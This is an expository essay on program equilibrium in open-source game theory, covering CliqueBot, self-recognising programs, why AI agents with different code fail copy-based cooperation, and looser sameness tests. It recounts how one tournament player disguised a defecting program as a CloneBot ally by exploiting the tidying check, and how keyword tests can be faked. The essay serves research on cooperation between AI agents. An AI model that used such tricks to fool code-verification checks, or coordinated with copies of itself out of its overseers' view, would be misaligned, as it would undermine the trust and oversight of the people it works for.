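# Why cooperation between identical programs fails when AI systems have different code, and what could replace it

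## Programs that read each other, and the rule of cooperating with copies

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they act. Its best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating, yet each does better by refusing, or "defecting". Two programs can escape the dilemma if each cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Under this rule, AI systems that different organisations build for different purposes would normally defect against each other, because their code would differ. Much of the later research is a search for a weaker condition than identical code that could also make cooperation possible.

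### The dilemma of the two funds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences that gave the game its name. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) replaces the prisoners with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units of utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is by a fund's own standards. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 places the same value on a dollar spent cleaning the streets of Town 2. Assume also that neither fund cares about the other's town.

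Payoffs here are in tens of thousands of units. If both funds give to the climate, each gets 4, because $20,000 goes to a cause that each values at 2 per dollar. If both give locally, each gets 3 from its own donation and nothing from the other's. If only Fund 1 gives to the climate, it gets 2, while Fund 2 gets 5, with 3 from its own donation and 2 from Fund 1's.

| Fund 1 gives to | Fund 2 gives to | Payoffs (Fund 1, Fund 2) | Payoffs minus 2 |
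|---|---|---|---|
| climate | climate | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| climate | own town | 2, 5 | 0, 3 |
| own town | climate | 5, 2 | 3, 0 |
| own town | own town | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Subtracting 2 from every payoff puts the game in a standard form without changing how the outcomes compare. Giving to the climate is now "cooperating" and giving to one's own town is "defecting". A fund that cooperates gives up 1, because by its own standards each dollar does 2 units of good instead of 3, and it gives the other fund a benefit, G, of 2. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes the whole game using only G: mutual cooperation pays G each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets G + 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever G is greater than 1, as it is for the funds.

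Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, which means it gives a fund a higher payoff whatever the other fund does. A fund that defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either fund could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same payoffs and adds that defecting is also the cautious choice, because it guarantees at least 1. So both funds clean their streets and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each.

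Conitzer and Oesterheld specify that this is the funds' final $10,000, which makes the game one-shot, so neither fund can respond to a defection later. When players expect to keep meeting, the threat of later defection can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future. Howard notes that a fixed number of rounds does not help. Both players defect in the last round because nothing follows it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The funds would benefit from a conditional donation, in which each gives to the climate provided that the other does. Code that both sides can read offers a way to make one.

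### Choosing a program in place of an action

Suppose AI systems manage both funds, and both funds publish the systems' code, perhaps because donors demand it or because outsiders may find bugs. Each fund is a principal, the person or organisation that a program acts for. In the program game, each principal submits a program, which takes the text of the other program as input and outputs an action, here cooperate or defect. The principals receive the payoffs of the base game, the game whose actions the programs choose.

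Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a compact definition. Write run(p‖q) for the action that program p outputs after reading program q. If principal 1 submits p and principal 2 submits q, principal 1 receives

U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p‖q), run(q‖p)),

where u₁ is principal 1's payoff in the base game. This is an ordinary game in which programs have taken the place of actions, so the ordinary idea of equilibrium applies to it. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither principal could gain by replacing only their own.

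The definition assumes that every program eventually returns an action, but two programs that each start by running the other would never finish. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by admitting only programs that halt on every admitted opponent. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a programming language without loops, and *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) assigns a default action to any machine that fails to produce a valid one.

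Letting programs read each other's code does not remove the equilibrium in which both defect. A program can ignore its input and always defect. If Fund 2 submits that program, nothing Fund 1 writes can change what it does, so Fund 1's best reply is to defect as well. Mutual defection therefore remains a program equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that the same is true of every Nash equilibrium of any base game in which no player randomises.

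Until recently, theorists wrote the programs for these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language-model agents write them. Each agent submitted a Python program that took the opponent's source code as input, and could revise its program over ten rounds after seeing what the opponent had submitted.

### CliqueBot and its equilibrium

The short rule from the opening looks like this as a program:

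```
CliqueBot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == own_text:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues chose the name in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. The program's second line checks whether the other program is a copy, a comparison that *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as byte for byte.

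CliqueBot has to compare its input with its own text, but it cannot simply store a complete copy of itself. As Rubinstein points out, the complete text would contain both the stored copy and the instructions around it, so it would always be longer than the copy. Howard's solution is to store only the instructions and use the stored text twice. The program consists of a block of instructions, A, followed by A again in quotation marks. A checks that the input begins with the quoted text and that the rest of the input is that same text in quotation marks. Any input that passes has the form A "A", which is the program's own text.

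Howard published a working self-recogniser in the programming language BASIC. It has 37 lines: 18 of instructions, 18 that store the same instructions as data, and a closing END. A loop goes through the stored lines twice, comparing them first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. Programmers call this construction quining, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that it is possible quite generally. Tennenholtz avoids this construction by assuming a language in which a program can refer directly to both submitted texts. He traces the underlying idea to John von Neumann, who observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

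A pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. If both funds submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each fund gets 2. Suppose Fund 1 switches to a different program X while Fund 2 keeps CliqueBot. The texts no longer match, so Fund 2's program defects. Fund 1 then gets 1 if X defects and 0 if X cooperates, both less than 2. The game is symmetric, so Fund 2 cannot gain by switching either. The same argument works for every dilemma of this form, because a principal who deviates exchanges G for at most 1, and G is always above 1.

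The dominance argument does not rule this out. Defecting still pays more against any fixed action, but a principal who changes programs cannot hold the other side's action fixed, because the other program reads the change and responds to it. The reasoning depends on the published text being the code that runs. If Fund 1 could publish CliqueBot and secretly run a program that defects, it would collect 3. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues count the perfectly reliable exchange of source code among the most artificial features of the set-up, but I see no way for the proof to do without it.

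The two principals also have to choose the same text. They can agree on one beforehand, as Oesterheld points out in his interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. No court has to enforce this agreement, because a fund that has agreed to submit CliqueBot loses by submitting anything else. If the funds had only promised each other to give to the climate, each would gain by breaking the promise.

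Howard also imagined a tournament in which five programs that always defect and five copies of MIRROR, his self-recognising program, each play every other program once. Each defector meets only defection, so it scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR program scores 2 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. If a small group of programs with different code entered a population made up entirely of MIRROR programs, the newcomers would do worse than the residents.

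### Who does the reasoning

CliqueBot compares two texts and returns an answer, without calculating which action has the higher payoff. The principals do all the strategic thinking earlier, when they decide what to submit. Rubinstein accordingly distinguishes rationality in choosing an action from rationality in choosing a machine. CliqueBot's cooperation looks like a mistake if we consider only the action, since its copy is going to cooperate and defecting would earn 3. But submitting CliqueBot is a best reply, because a program that defected to earn the 3 would have a different text, and the opposing CliqueBot would defect against it.

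The distinction lets Conitzer and Oesterheld analyse the funds with standard game theory, treating the principals as the players. They concede that this leaves open how an AI agent should itself reason or learn when it faces a similar agent. One proposal is for the agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what a copy will choose, but this is a separate and much more disputed argument. Howard started from an argument of this kind that Anatol Rapoport made in 1966, and turned to programs to avoid puzzles about free will and backwards causation.

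Rubinstein compares the copy rule, "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", with a more natural-sounding one, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", where C stands for cooperating. When both players adopt the second rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with it, so it does not determine what either should do. The copy rule avoids this problem because a program can check whether its opponent is like it without first working out what the opponent will do.

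### The folk theorem

Several people arrived at the copy rule over two decades. Preston McAfee stated it in an unpublished 1984 paper, as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation. Howard learned of that paper only when his own was about to go to print. Rubinstein followed Howard's construction in 1998 and presented the pair of self-recognising machines as an equilibrium. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits all four, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz in particular with extending the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to games in general.

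That extension is a folk theorem, game theorists' name for a result about which payoffs equilibria can sustain. It relies on each player's minimax value, the most a player can get when the others try to minimise that player's payoff. For each fund this value is 1, because the worst the other fund can do is defect, and the best reply to defection yields 1. Tennenholtz proves that any combination of strategies, including randomised ones, is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least their minimax value. No program equilibrium gives a player less than that value.

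This allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose Fund 1 always gives to the climate while Fund 2 does so only with probability 1/2. Fund 1's expected payoff is then 1 and Fund 2's is 2.5. Neither is below 1, so some program equilibrium produces this lopsided result. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists having many equilibria as a drawback of full transparency, because the players still have to settle on one.

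Tennenholtz's proof also uses the copy test. All players submit the same text, which contains each player's part in the intended outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. Each program compares the submitted texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its own player's part. If one player's text differs, it plays the strategy that holds that player to the minimax value. For the lopsided outcome, the common program would defect if the two texts differed. If they matched, it would cooperate when running for Fund 1 and toss a coin when running for Fund 2. Identical texts can thus produce different actions, provided the program is told which player it represents. But the construction still requires identical texts, so it is as sensitive to a stray character as CliqueBot is.

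### Two ways to go wrong

A rule for deciding whom to cooperate with can fail in two ways. Missed cooperation means defecting against a partner who would have cooperated in return. Exploitation means cooperating with a partner who defects. In the standard form of the game, missed cooperation leaves each player with 1 instead of G, a loss of G − 1. Exploitation leaves the cooperator with 0 instead of the 1 it would have secured by defecting, a loss of 1 whatever the value of G. For the funds, both losses are 10,000 units of utility in the original figures. With a larger G, missed cooperation is the larger loss, and a principal has more reason to accept some risk of exploitation to avoid missing cooperation.

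Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent exists that defects against it while it cooperates. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and those programs cooperate back. Howard compares this to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label and also disposes them to help others who bear it. Mutants that keep the label but lose the helpfulness can exploit everyone else. CliqueBot's label is its entire program, so another program cannot display the label without also having the behaviour. However, CliqueBot also defects against programs that would have cooperated with it if their code differs from its own by even a single space.

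## Why agents working for different principals fail the copy test

A single extra space stops two CliqueBots from cooperating, and programs that two organisations write separately will usually differ by much more than that. The case against relying on the copy rule is a short argument:

1. Two programs that follow the copy rule cooperate only if their texts are identical.
2. Agents that work for different principals have different texts.
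3. So these agents defect against each other, although both principals would prefer mutual cooperation.

The first statement is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on the claim that different principals' agents have different texts. That claim is about how people build AI systems.

Suppose Fund 1 submits one version of CliqueBot and Fund 2 submits another. Both programs defect and each fund gets 1. This pair is not a program equilibrium, because either fund could raise both payoffs from 1 to 2 by submitting the other's text. But if both funds switch at once, they swap texts and still don't match. The copy rule has replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma with a coordination problem, in which the funds need to choose the same text and may not care much which.

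### From a stray space to a different purpose

Two programs can fail the copy test because of a difference in text that doesn't affect what they do. Howard had already noted that adding spaces to a program makes it a different "type" of player, although in most programming languages the spaces don't change the program's behavior, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) report in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gives the example of a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. Oesterheld described a slightly larger difference to Filan. One programmer tells the program to cooperate if the texts are equal and otherwise defect, while the other tells it to defect if they are different and otherwise cooperate. Both programmers had the same idea, but their programs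 defect against each other because the texts differ.

The choice of programming language matters too. Critch points out that a C++ version and a Python version of the rule will defect against each other, and Tennenholtz avoids the problem by assuming that all players write in one agreed language. Barasz and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in logic, where two CliqueBots fail to match because they use different schemes for encoding programs as numbers.

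These differences can arise even when the programmers agree. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different CliqueBot. Programmers working years apart would have the same problem. Nakayama, an economist who studies self-recognising programs, calls this drawback an inability to cooperate with kin.

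With enough care, programmers could remove all of these differences. But Conitzer and Oesterheld say that the two AIs might necessarily have very different code, since each may contain code specific to its own fund's cause areas. For instance, Fund 1's system may need code to compare street-cleaning contractors in Town 1, which Fund 2 has no use for.

Even the shortest possible programs have this problem. A real fund's program has to specify where the money goes, whereas in the abstract game both programs just return the word "Defect". Fund 1's CliqueBot would end with an instruction to pay for street cleaning in Town 1, and Fund 2's with the same instruction for Town 2. If the two texts were otherwise identical, that one-digit difference would still make both programs defect, and each fund would pay to clean its own town's streets.

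For agents that run on large language models, the text of a short program is only part of what would have to match. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, list what two such agents must share to be exact copies:

- the base model
- its quantization, which is the rounding of the model's numerical weights to save memory
- the orchestration, meaning the surrounding software that runs the agent
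- the prompt instructions

Cooper and colleagues consider it rare in practice for an agent to meet its exact copy. Agents working for different principals are especially likely to have different prompts, because a principal usually explains what it wants in the prompt. They suggest treating prompts as the programs of a program game, with the models as their interpreters. The copy test would then compare the two funds' prompts, which differ because Fund 1's mentions Town 1 and Fund 2's mentions Town 2.

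Kundu and colleagues observe that interacting agents often run on the same model family, and sometimes on the same AI system, partly because users choose from the few most capable models. Two funds' agents might therefore have identical weights and differ only in a paragraph of instructions. They would still fail the copy test, just as two programs with nothing in common would.

### The odds of matching by chance

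Suppose both funds decide to use the copy rule but have no contact with each other. There are N interchangeable versions of the program, and each fund picks one at random. Whichever version Fund 1 picks, Fund 2 picks the same one with probability 1/N. They then get G each, and otherwise they get 1 each, so the expected payoff is

(1/N) × G + (1 − 1/N) × 1 = 1 + (G − 1)/N.

For the funds G is 2, which makes the expected payoff 1 + 1/N.

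| Interchangeable versions (N) | Chance of a match | Expected payoff at G = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.125 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01 |

Eight is a realistic number for a small program. *Galápagos* (2024) describes a tool that uses language models to write alternative versions of a program and verifies that they are equivalent to the original. From 30 reference programs it produced 234 equivalent variants, just under eight each, and 126 of these remained different even after compilation and optimisation. The number of possible versions has no upper limit, since a programmer can always add another space. Engineers use several versions of critical code so that a fault affecting one need not affect the others, and an organisation that does this makes an accidental match even less likely.

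It may be too pessimistic to assume that the funds pick at random among versions of a very short program, because some versions are more obvious than others. If each fund picks the most obvious version with probability 0.9, they both pick it 81% of the time, and the expected payoff is at least 1.81. Longer programs can differ in many more places. Suppose two programmers would write any given line identically with probability 99%, independently of the other lines. They would produce the same 37-line program, the length of Howard's self-recogniser, about 69% of the time. For a program of 1,000 lines, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Programs that only play the dilemma might therefore match by chance, but two complete systems for managing a fund are very unlikely to.

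Each of these failures is a missed chance to cooperate. No version of CliqueBot can be exploited, so a fund that picks one at random is safe from exploitation, but it may gain almost nothing.

In a larger population, Barasz and colleagues expect something like "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". In Howard's imagined tournament, the five MIRROR programs scored 13 each because they shared the same text. If three had used one text and two another, the three would have scored 11 each and the two 10 each. With five different texts, every MIRROR program would have scored 9, no better than the defectors.

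### One program for both funds

The best reply to the fragility argument is that the funds do not have to submit different texts, however different their aims. For any two programs, there is a longer text that contains both and runs one or the other depending on who is using it. The program in Tennenholtz's folk theorem selects each player's part in this way, using a variable called MY_INDEX for the player's number. The funds could submit the following program:

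```
JointFund(opponent_text, role):
    if opponent_text == own_text:
        donate to the climate
    else if role == 1:
        donate to Town 1
    else:
        donate to Town 2
```

If both funds submit this text, the texts match, both donate to the climate, and each gets 2. A fund that submits anything else gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The lines for Town 1 and Town 2 could be any length, so each branch could contain that fund's entire system for choosing local projects. The funds can therefore submit identical programs that include code specific to each cause. Conitzer and Oesterheld's "necessarily" is right, if at all, only about agents whose principals develop them separately.

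The role number must come from outside the text, because writing a 1 into one copy and a 2 into the other would make the copies differ again. If the roles are unequal, the funds must also be unable to choose their own numbers. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the funds' payoffs, the first would get 1.2 and the second 2.4. If the fund with the worse role could claim the better one, both funds would cooperate 60% of the time, and that fund's payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.6. Tennenholtz's set-up prevents this because the role number always corresponds to the player who uses the program.

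Funds can use a joint program only if they agree on its text beforehand, so it does not help an agent that meets a partner its designers had never heard of. Joint programs also become unwieldy as the number of partners grows. Ten funds that might meet in any pairing would need 45 joint programs, or a single program containing all ten causes, which all of them would have to replace when an eleventh fund joined.

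The principals must also agree on one joint program. In the funds' symmetric game an equal arrangement is the obvious choice, but principals with different budgets might each favour a different one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes how such bargaining can fail even when programs can condition their actions on each other's code. In its example, two players each want a different slot. Each expects the other to submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists on the opposite one. The best reply to such a program is to insist, so both players insist and end up with different slots. Each player chose the best program given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Two funds could fail in the same way if each submitted the joint text it preferred and expected the other to adopt it. The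 texts would differ, and each fund would get 1.

To write the joint text, each fund has to show the other its cause-specific code in advance. That matters little to these two funds, which publish their code anyway, but it could rule out the whole plan for competitors. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan that firms with automated trading programs do not want competitors to know how those programs work. Each fund would also run a text that its partner had partly written, so it would need to check that the partner's part could not take effect in its own role.

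Any later change to the program requires a new agreement. Suppose each fund revises its part once a month, and the other takes three days to adopt each revision. If the delays never overlap, the texts differ on 72 days of the year. In a one-shot game played on a random day, the funds then have about a 20% chance of failing to cooperate, which reduces the expected payoff from 2 to 1.8. The funds could avoid the gap by switching at the same moment, but they would have to arrange that for every revision.

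Barasz and colleagues consider another way to keep the copy test, which is to give each program a list of texts it will cooperate with. They warn that the list should include only programs that would cooperate back. Suppose Fund 1 adds Fund 2's ordinary CliqueBot to its list. Fund 1's program now cooperates, but Fund 2's program defects because Fund 1's text differs from its own. Fund 2 exploits Fund 1, getting 3 while Fund 1 gets 0. Without the addition, both programs would have defected.

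To be safe, the two programs must list each other. They cannot each contain the other's complete text, because each text would then have to be longer than the other. A variant of Howard's construction solves this by having both programs store both sets of instructions and use them to rebuild either text. But then each fund's program contains the other fund's instructions, which brings back the joint program's problems with disclosure and updating. Barasz and colleagues object that people have to work out beforehand which programs belong on the list, and that the program cannot evaluate a new one itself.

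### What "robust" would have to mean

Researchers usually say that CliqueBot lacks robustness. Critch calls cooperation robust when programs are unexploitable, achieve mutual cooperation with a variety of opponents, and give those opponents no incentive to deviate. This definition leaves open how wide the variety must be. Oesterheld told Filan in February 2026 that robustness in this field is an intuitive aim that researchers usually leave informal, rather than a solution concept (a precise rule for which outcomes count as solutions of a game). He recalled that a game theorist at his conference poster found the omission strange. His paper "Robust Program Equilibrium" does not define a solution concept of that name.

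The standard equilibrium concepts do not fill the gap. Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody can gain by deviating, and CliqueBot satisfies it by punishing every deviation, including the harmless ones. Trembling-hand equilibrium, which Oesterheld mentioned for comparison, also requires a strategy to remain a best reply when the other player might choose something else by mistake. CliqueBot can meet that requirement too. Suppose Fund 2 intends to submit CliqueBot but submits another program with a small probability δ. If Fund 1 submits CliqueBot, it gets at least 2 − δ, because it never gets less than 1. With any other program it gets at most 1 + 2δ, so CliqueBot is the best reply whenever δ is below one third. The requirement concerns only whether Fund 1 would gain by changing its program, so CliqueBot can meet it even though both funds lose the benefits of cooperation when Fund 2's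 mistake is a stray space.

A definition of robustness would first have to state which changes to a program are harmless. Cooper and colleagues offer the partial criterion that two programs that act the same should be treated the same. This covers a comment added to a program that always cooperates, but it does not cover CliqueBot and the version with reversed branches. Filan noticed that these two act differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's, so the criterion does not require anyone to treat them alike. He suggested comparing programs only by how they act towards impartial opponents, starting from one simple program so that the definition is not circular. Oesterheld replied that his work with Cooper and Conitzer contains a recursive definition that partly addresses the issue, but that the details are complicated.

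A more demanding definition could also treat differences in how programs secure cooperation as harmless. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld examines four programs. Three look for proofs about the opponent, and the fourth usually runs the opponent's program and copies its action. With suitable settings, every pair of these programs cooperates, while CliqueBot defects against all four. But a definition could not simply reward cooperation with as many programs as possible, because the highest score would then go to a program that always cooperates, which any defector can exploit.

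The definition would also have to specify how strongly a program should react to a small but real fault. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a partner who cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. If Fund 2 does this while Fund 1 always cooperates, Fund 2 gains from the shortfall, getting 2.05 while Fund 1 gets 1.9. Fund 1 can remove that gain by cooperating only 97.5% of the time. Fund 2 then gets 2 and Fund 1 gets 1.925. CliqueBot instead stops cooperating entirely. If Fund 2 still cooperates 95% of the time, Fund 1 then gets 2.9 and Fund 2 only 0.05, a severe punishment for a small shortfall. A milder response is possible only if Fund 1's program can predict how often the other will cooperate, which it can't do just by checking whether the two texts are identical.

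## Looser tests of sameness: tidied text, shared modules, equal behaviour

The simplest fix is to keep comparing the two programs but ignore differences that shouldn't matter. The test can range from ignoring stray spaces to ignoring the text altogether and comparing only what the programs do. A looser test lets a fund cooperate with more partners, but it may also accept a program that defects.

### Tidying the text before comparing it

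A program can put both texts into a standard form before comparing them. It might delete the comments, reduce every run of spaces to one, and rename the variables v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance. If tidy(p) is the standard form of program p, the program cooperates if tidy(opponent_text) equals tidy(own_text) and defects otherwise. Two funds whose programs differ only in spacing or variable names now get 2 each instead of 1.

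The version of CliqueBot with reversed branches still fails, because "if equal, cooperate" and "if different, defect" remain different after this tidying. A programmer could add a rule that rewrites one as the other, and more rules for other common variations, but the list of rules has no natural end. An optimising compiler, which simplifies a program while translating it into machine code, is one of the most thorough tidying tools in everyday use. Even so, more than half of the rewritten programs in *Galápagos* were still different texts after compilation.

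Tidying also helps only if both programs do it in the same way. An older CliqueBot has no tidying code, so its text still differs from a newer program's after the newer one tidies both. A later program with a better tidier will likewise differ from its predecessors. Tidying lets each entry on a list of accepted programs cover all its cosmetic variants, but the list still can't include a program that nobody has written yet.

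Tidying can lead to exploitation if it removes something that affects what a program does. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line show which lines belong to an if-statement. Suppose Fund 2 submits this:

```
action = Cooperate
if tidy(opponent_text) != tidy(own_text):
    record_mismatch()
    action = Defect
return action
```

Fund 1 submits the same text but moves the fourth line four spaces to the left. That line no longer depends on the condition, so Fund 1's program always defects. If the tidier ignores spaces at the start of lines, the two tidied texts match, and Fund 2's program cooperates. Fund 1 gets 3 and Fund 2 gets 0. A tidier is safe only if any two programs with the same tidied text also behave the same way.

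### Looking for a word

A much cruder test searches the opponent's text for a specific word or phrase. Filan took part in a tournament in which many programs cooperated if they found a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". The test allows programs to differ in every other way, including in their cause-specific code, so funds that know the word will rarely miss a chance to cooperate. The word acts as the green beard in Howard's comparison, but nothing connects it to the program's behaviour. Fund 1 could paste it into a program that always defects, and every program that relied on the word would cooperate with that program.

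Filan doubted that the strategy fully makes sense, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing when programs must be short and fast. Oesterheld was more critical of an earlier tournament, which he placed around 2014. As he remembered it, programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word, and the winning program included the expected words but defected anyway.

The published scores don't fully support this. Oesterheld seems to have meant a contest that Alex Mennen ran on the web forum LessWrong. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries and names Margaret Sy as the winner, with 39 points. Sy's program ignored its opponents' code and chose at random, favouring defection (80% of the time, according to one participant). The second- and third-place programs also ignored the code and chose at random.

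Oesterheld's description fits a different entry better. A player called selbram submitted a program that defected against everyone but contained the word "quine", which another program, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, treated as a reason to cooperate. Selbram's program shared fourth place in the official results, but came second when a reader reran the tournament 100 times to reduce the influence of luck. It averaged 36.15 points, ahead of Sy's program with 34.95. The new leader, with 37.08, defected against everything except three programs that always cooperate.

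Even selbram's success is weak evidence that faking a keyword works. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot would also have cooperated with a plain defector whose code contained none of the words it looked for. Also, selbram had not planted the word as bait. Selbram's program was meant to copy its opponents' behaviour, with an extra check to catch those that didn't simulate their opponents properly, and selbram had expected a good deal of mutual cooperation.

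Another entrant had written a program that tried to recognise itself. After the contest, this entrant advised anyone facing the same programs again to put the token "LightninRoy" in their source. If the program looked only for that token, the advice would have worked equally well for defectors.

A secret word would be harder for outsiders to fake, but allies who know it can still put it in a program that defects. It also stops being secret once someone publishes a program that contains it, and both funds publish their code.

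### Comparing only the code that makes the decision

The funds' real difficulty is that each program contains code for its own cause. They could agree on a shared decision module and compare only that:

```
ModuleBot(opponent_text):
    if decision_part(opponent_text) == decision_part(own_text):
        donate to the climate
    else:
        run own local_part
```

Fund 1's local part handles street cleaning in Town 1 and Fund 2's handles it in Town 2, and the test ignores both. If the decision parts match, both funds give to the climate and get 2 each. If Fund 1 changes its decision part, Fund 2's program defects and Fund 1 gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, provided the local part can't affect the decision.

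This removes much of the inconvenience of a joint program. The funds have to agree only on the decision module, and either can revise its local part every month without asking the other. Ten funds could share one module instead of writing a joint program for every pair. But a stranger with a different decision module still fails the test.

The proviso about the local part is hard to satisfy. Suppose the module cooperates only if the benefit G is above 1, and takes its estimate of G from the local part. Fund 1 could write a local part that always returns 0. Its decision module would match Fund 2's exactly, but Fund 1 would defect while Fund 2 cooperated. Fund 1 could also defect after the decision. If the local part defines the instruction "donate to the climate", Fund 1 could define it as a payment to a street-cleaning company. The funds must therefore compare everything that feeds into the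 decision and everything that carries it out.

For agents that run on language models, the model itself is an obvious candidate for the shared module. But comparing only the weights would be unsafe, because a prompt can include an instruction to defect.

### CloneBot and its payload

*The Darwin Game* (2020) describes a LessWrong tournament in which players tried module comparison. The organiser, lsusr, paired programs for at least 100 turns at a time. On each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number; otherwise, neither scored. The more points a program earned, the more copies of it entered the next round. Programs could read their opponents' code.

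A player called Vanilla_cabs proposed an alliance whose members would share a program called CloneBot. In an earlier tournament of this kind, a group whose programs recognised each other had nearly won, but one member had played both sides and exploited the rest, so Vanilla_cabs wanted the code to enforce the agreement this time. When two CloneBots met, they would alternate between 2 and 3, which gives each an average of 2.5 points per turn. If the alliance was large enough, they would play 3 against outsiders. After a set round, the allies would compete with each other, so each member wrote a function for that stage, called the payload. CloneBot's test ignored the payload's contents but required the rest of the code to match.

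The two CloneBots also used their payloads to decide which of them had to play 3 first. They compared the payload texts and took the round number into account. The payload, which was the part of the code that the test ignored, therefore supplied the role number that a joint program has to get from outside.

Ten players joined, and several looked for ways to cheat. In an early version, a member could add code after the payload that redefined the functions the test had just compared. A player called Taleuntum found a weakness of this kind and planned to exploit it. Vanilla_cabs later said the gap was a deliberate test of whom to trust, and that only one of the about three people who saw the code early had reported it.

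The final check required the code before the payload to match after tidying, and every line after that point to begin with at least eight spaces, which in Python kept it inside the payload function. A member called Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a way past this check and found one in the tidying. CloneBot split each text into lines with a standard Python function that treats the group separator, an obscure control character, as the end of a line, but Python doesn't treat it that way when it runs a program.

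Multicore replaced the line breaks with group separators, starting from a comment in CloneBot's main function. Once tidied, the text matched CloneBot's line for line. But Python treated everything from that comment to the payload as one long comment, so it skipped that text and ran Multicore's own code. The program passed as a clone while following a different strategy. It cooperated with the clones, exploited weak programs, and was designed to keep cooperating with outsiders as the clones became more aggressive towards them.

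Bugs in the game engine had spoiled two earlier runs. In the run that counted, according to *The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020), Multicore's program took the lead between rounds 21 and 40, and by the end every other program had died out. The alliance never reached its planned showdown in round 90, so the honest members' payloads never ran. Vanilla_cabs thought the alliance had probably been instrumental in Multicore's victory.

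Multicore broke the alliance's agreement but did not exploit the clones by defecting against them. It had nothing to gain from defecting, since the best reply to a program that alternates 2 and 3 is to alternate 3 and 2. In the funds' game, by contrast, a program that got past the same check could defect and earn 3, leaving its partner with 0.

One member had suggested a stricter rule requiring the whole payload to fit on one line. Vanilla_cabs thought the idea worth considering but feared that some members would then submit invalid programs. The alliance used the looser rule, which reduced that risk but let Multicore in.

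### Comparing what the programs do

Every test so far compares text. The alternative is to compare what the programs do. Programs p and q are behaviourally equivalent if run(p‖x) = run(q‖x) for every opponent x, even if p is written in Python and q in C++. The funds would first have to translate their outputs, so that "pay Town 1" and "pay Town 2" both count as "defect".

Van der Hoek and colleagues write down a version of CliqueBot that compares the meanings of the two programs' texts instead of the texts themselves. No program could exploit it. Suppose this version, p, cooperates with q because the two are equivalent. Then q must do the same thing on reading p as p does on reading itself, which is to cooperate.

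Nobody can write a comparison that gives the right answer for every pair of programs because, as van der Hoek and colleagues note, equivalence is undecidable. This is a case of Rice's theorem. For any property that depends only on what a program computes, no procedure can always tell whether a given program has it, unless all programs do or none do.

No procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, even when every program in the game is certain to halt. We can build a program T for the funds' game from any computer program M. T counts the characters in its opponent's text, runs M for that many steps, and cooperates if M has finished by then. Otherwise it defects. If M never finishes, T defects against everyone and is equivalent to a program that always defects. If M does finish, T cooperates with every opponent whose text is long enough, so it is not equivalent to that program.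 A procedure that could decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every M.

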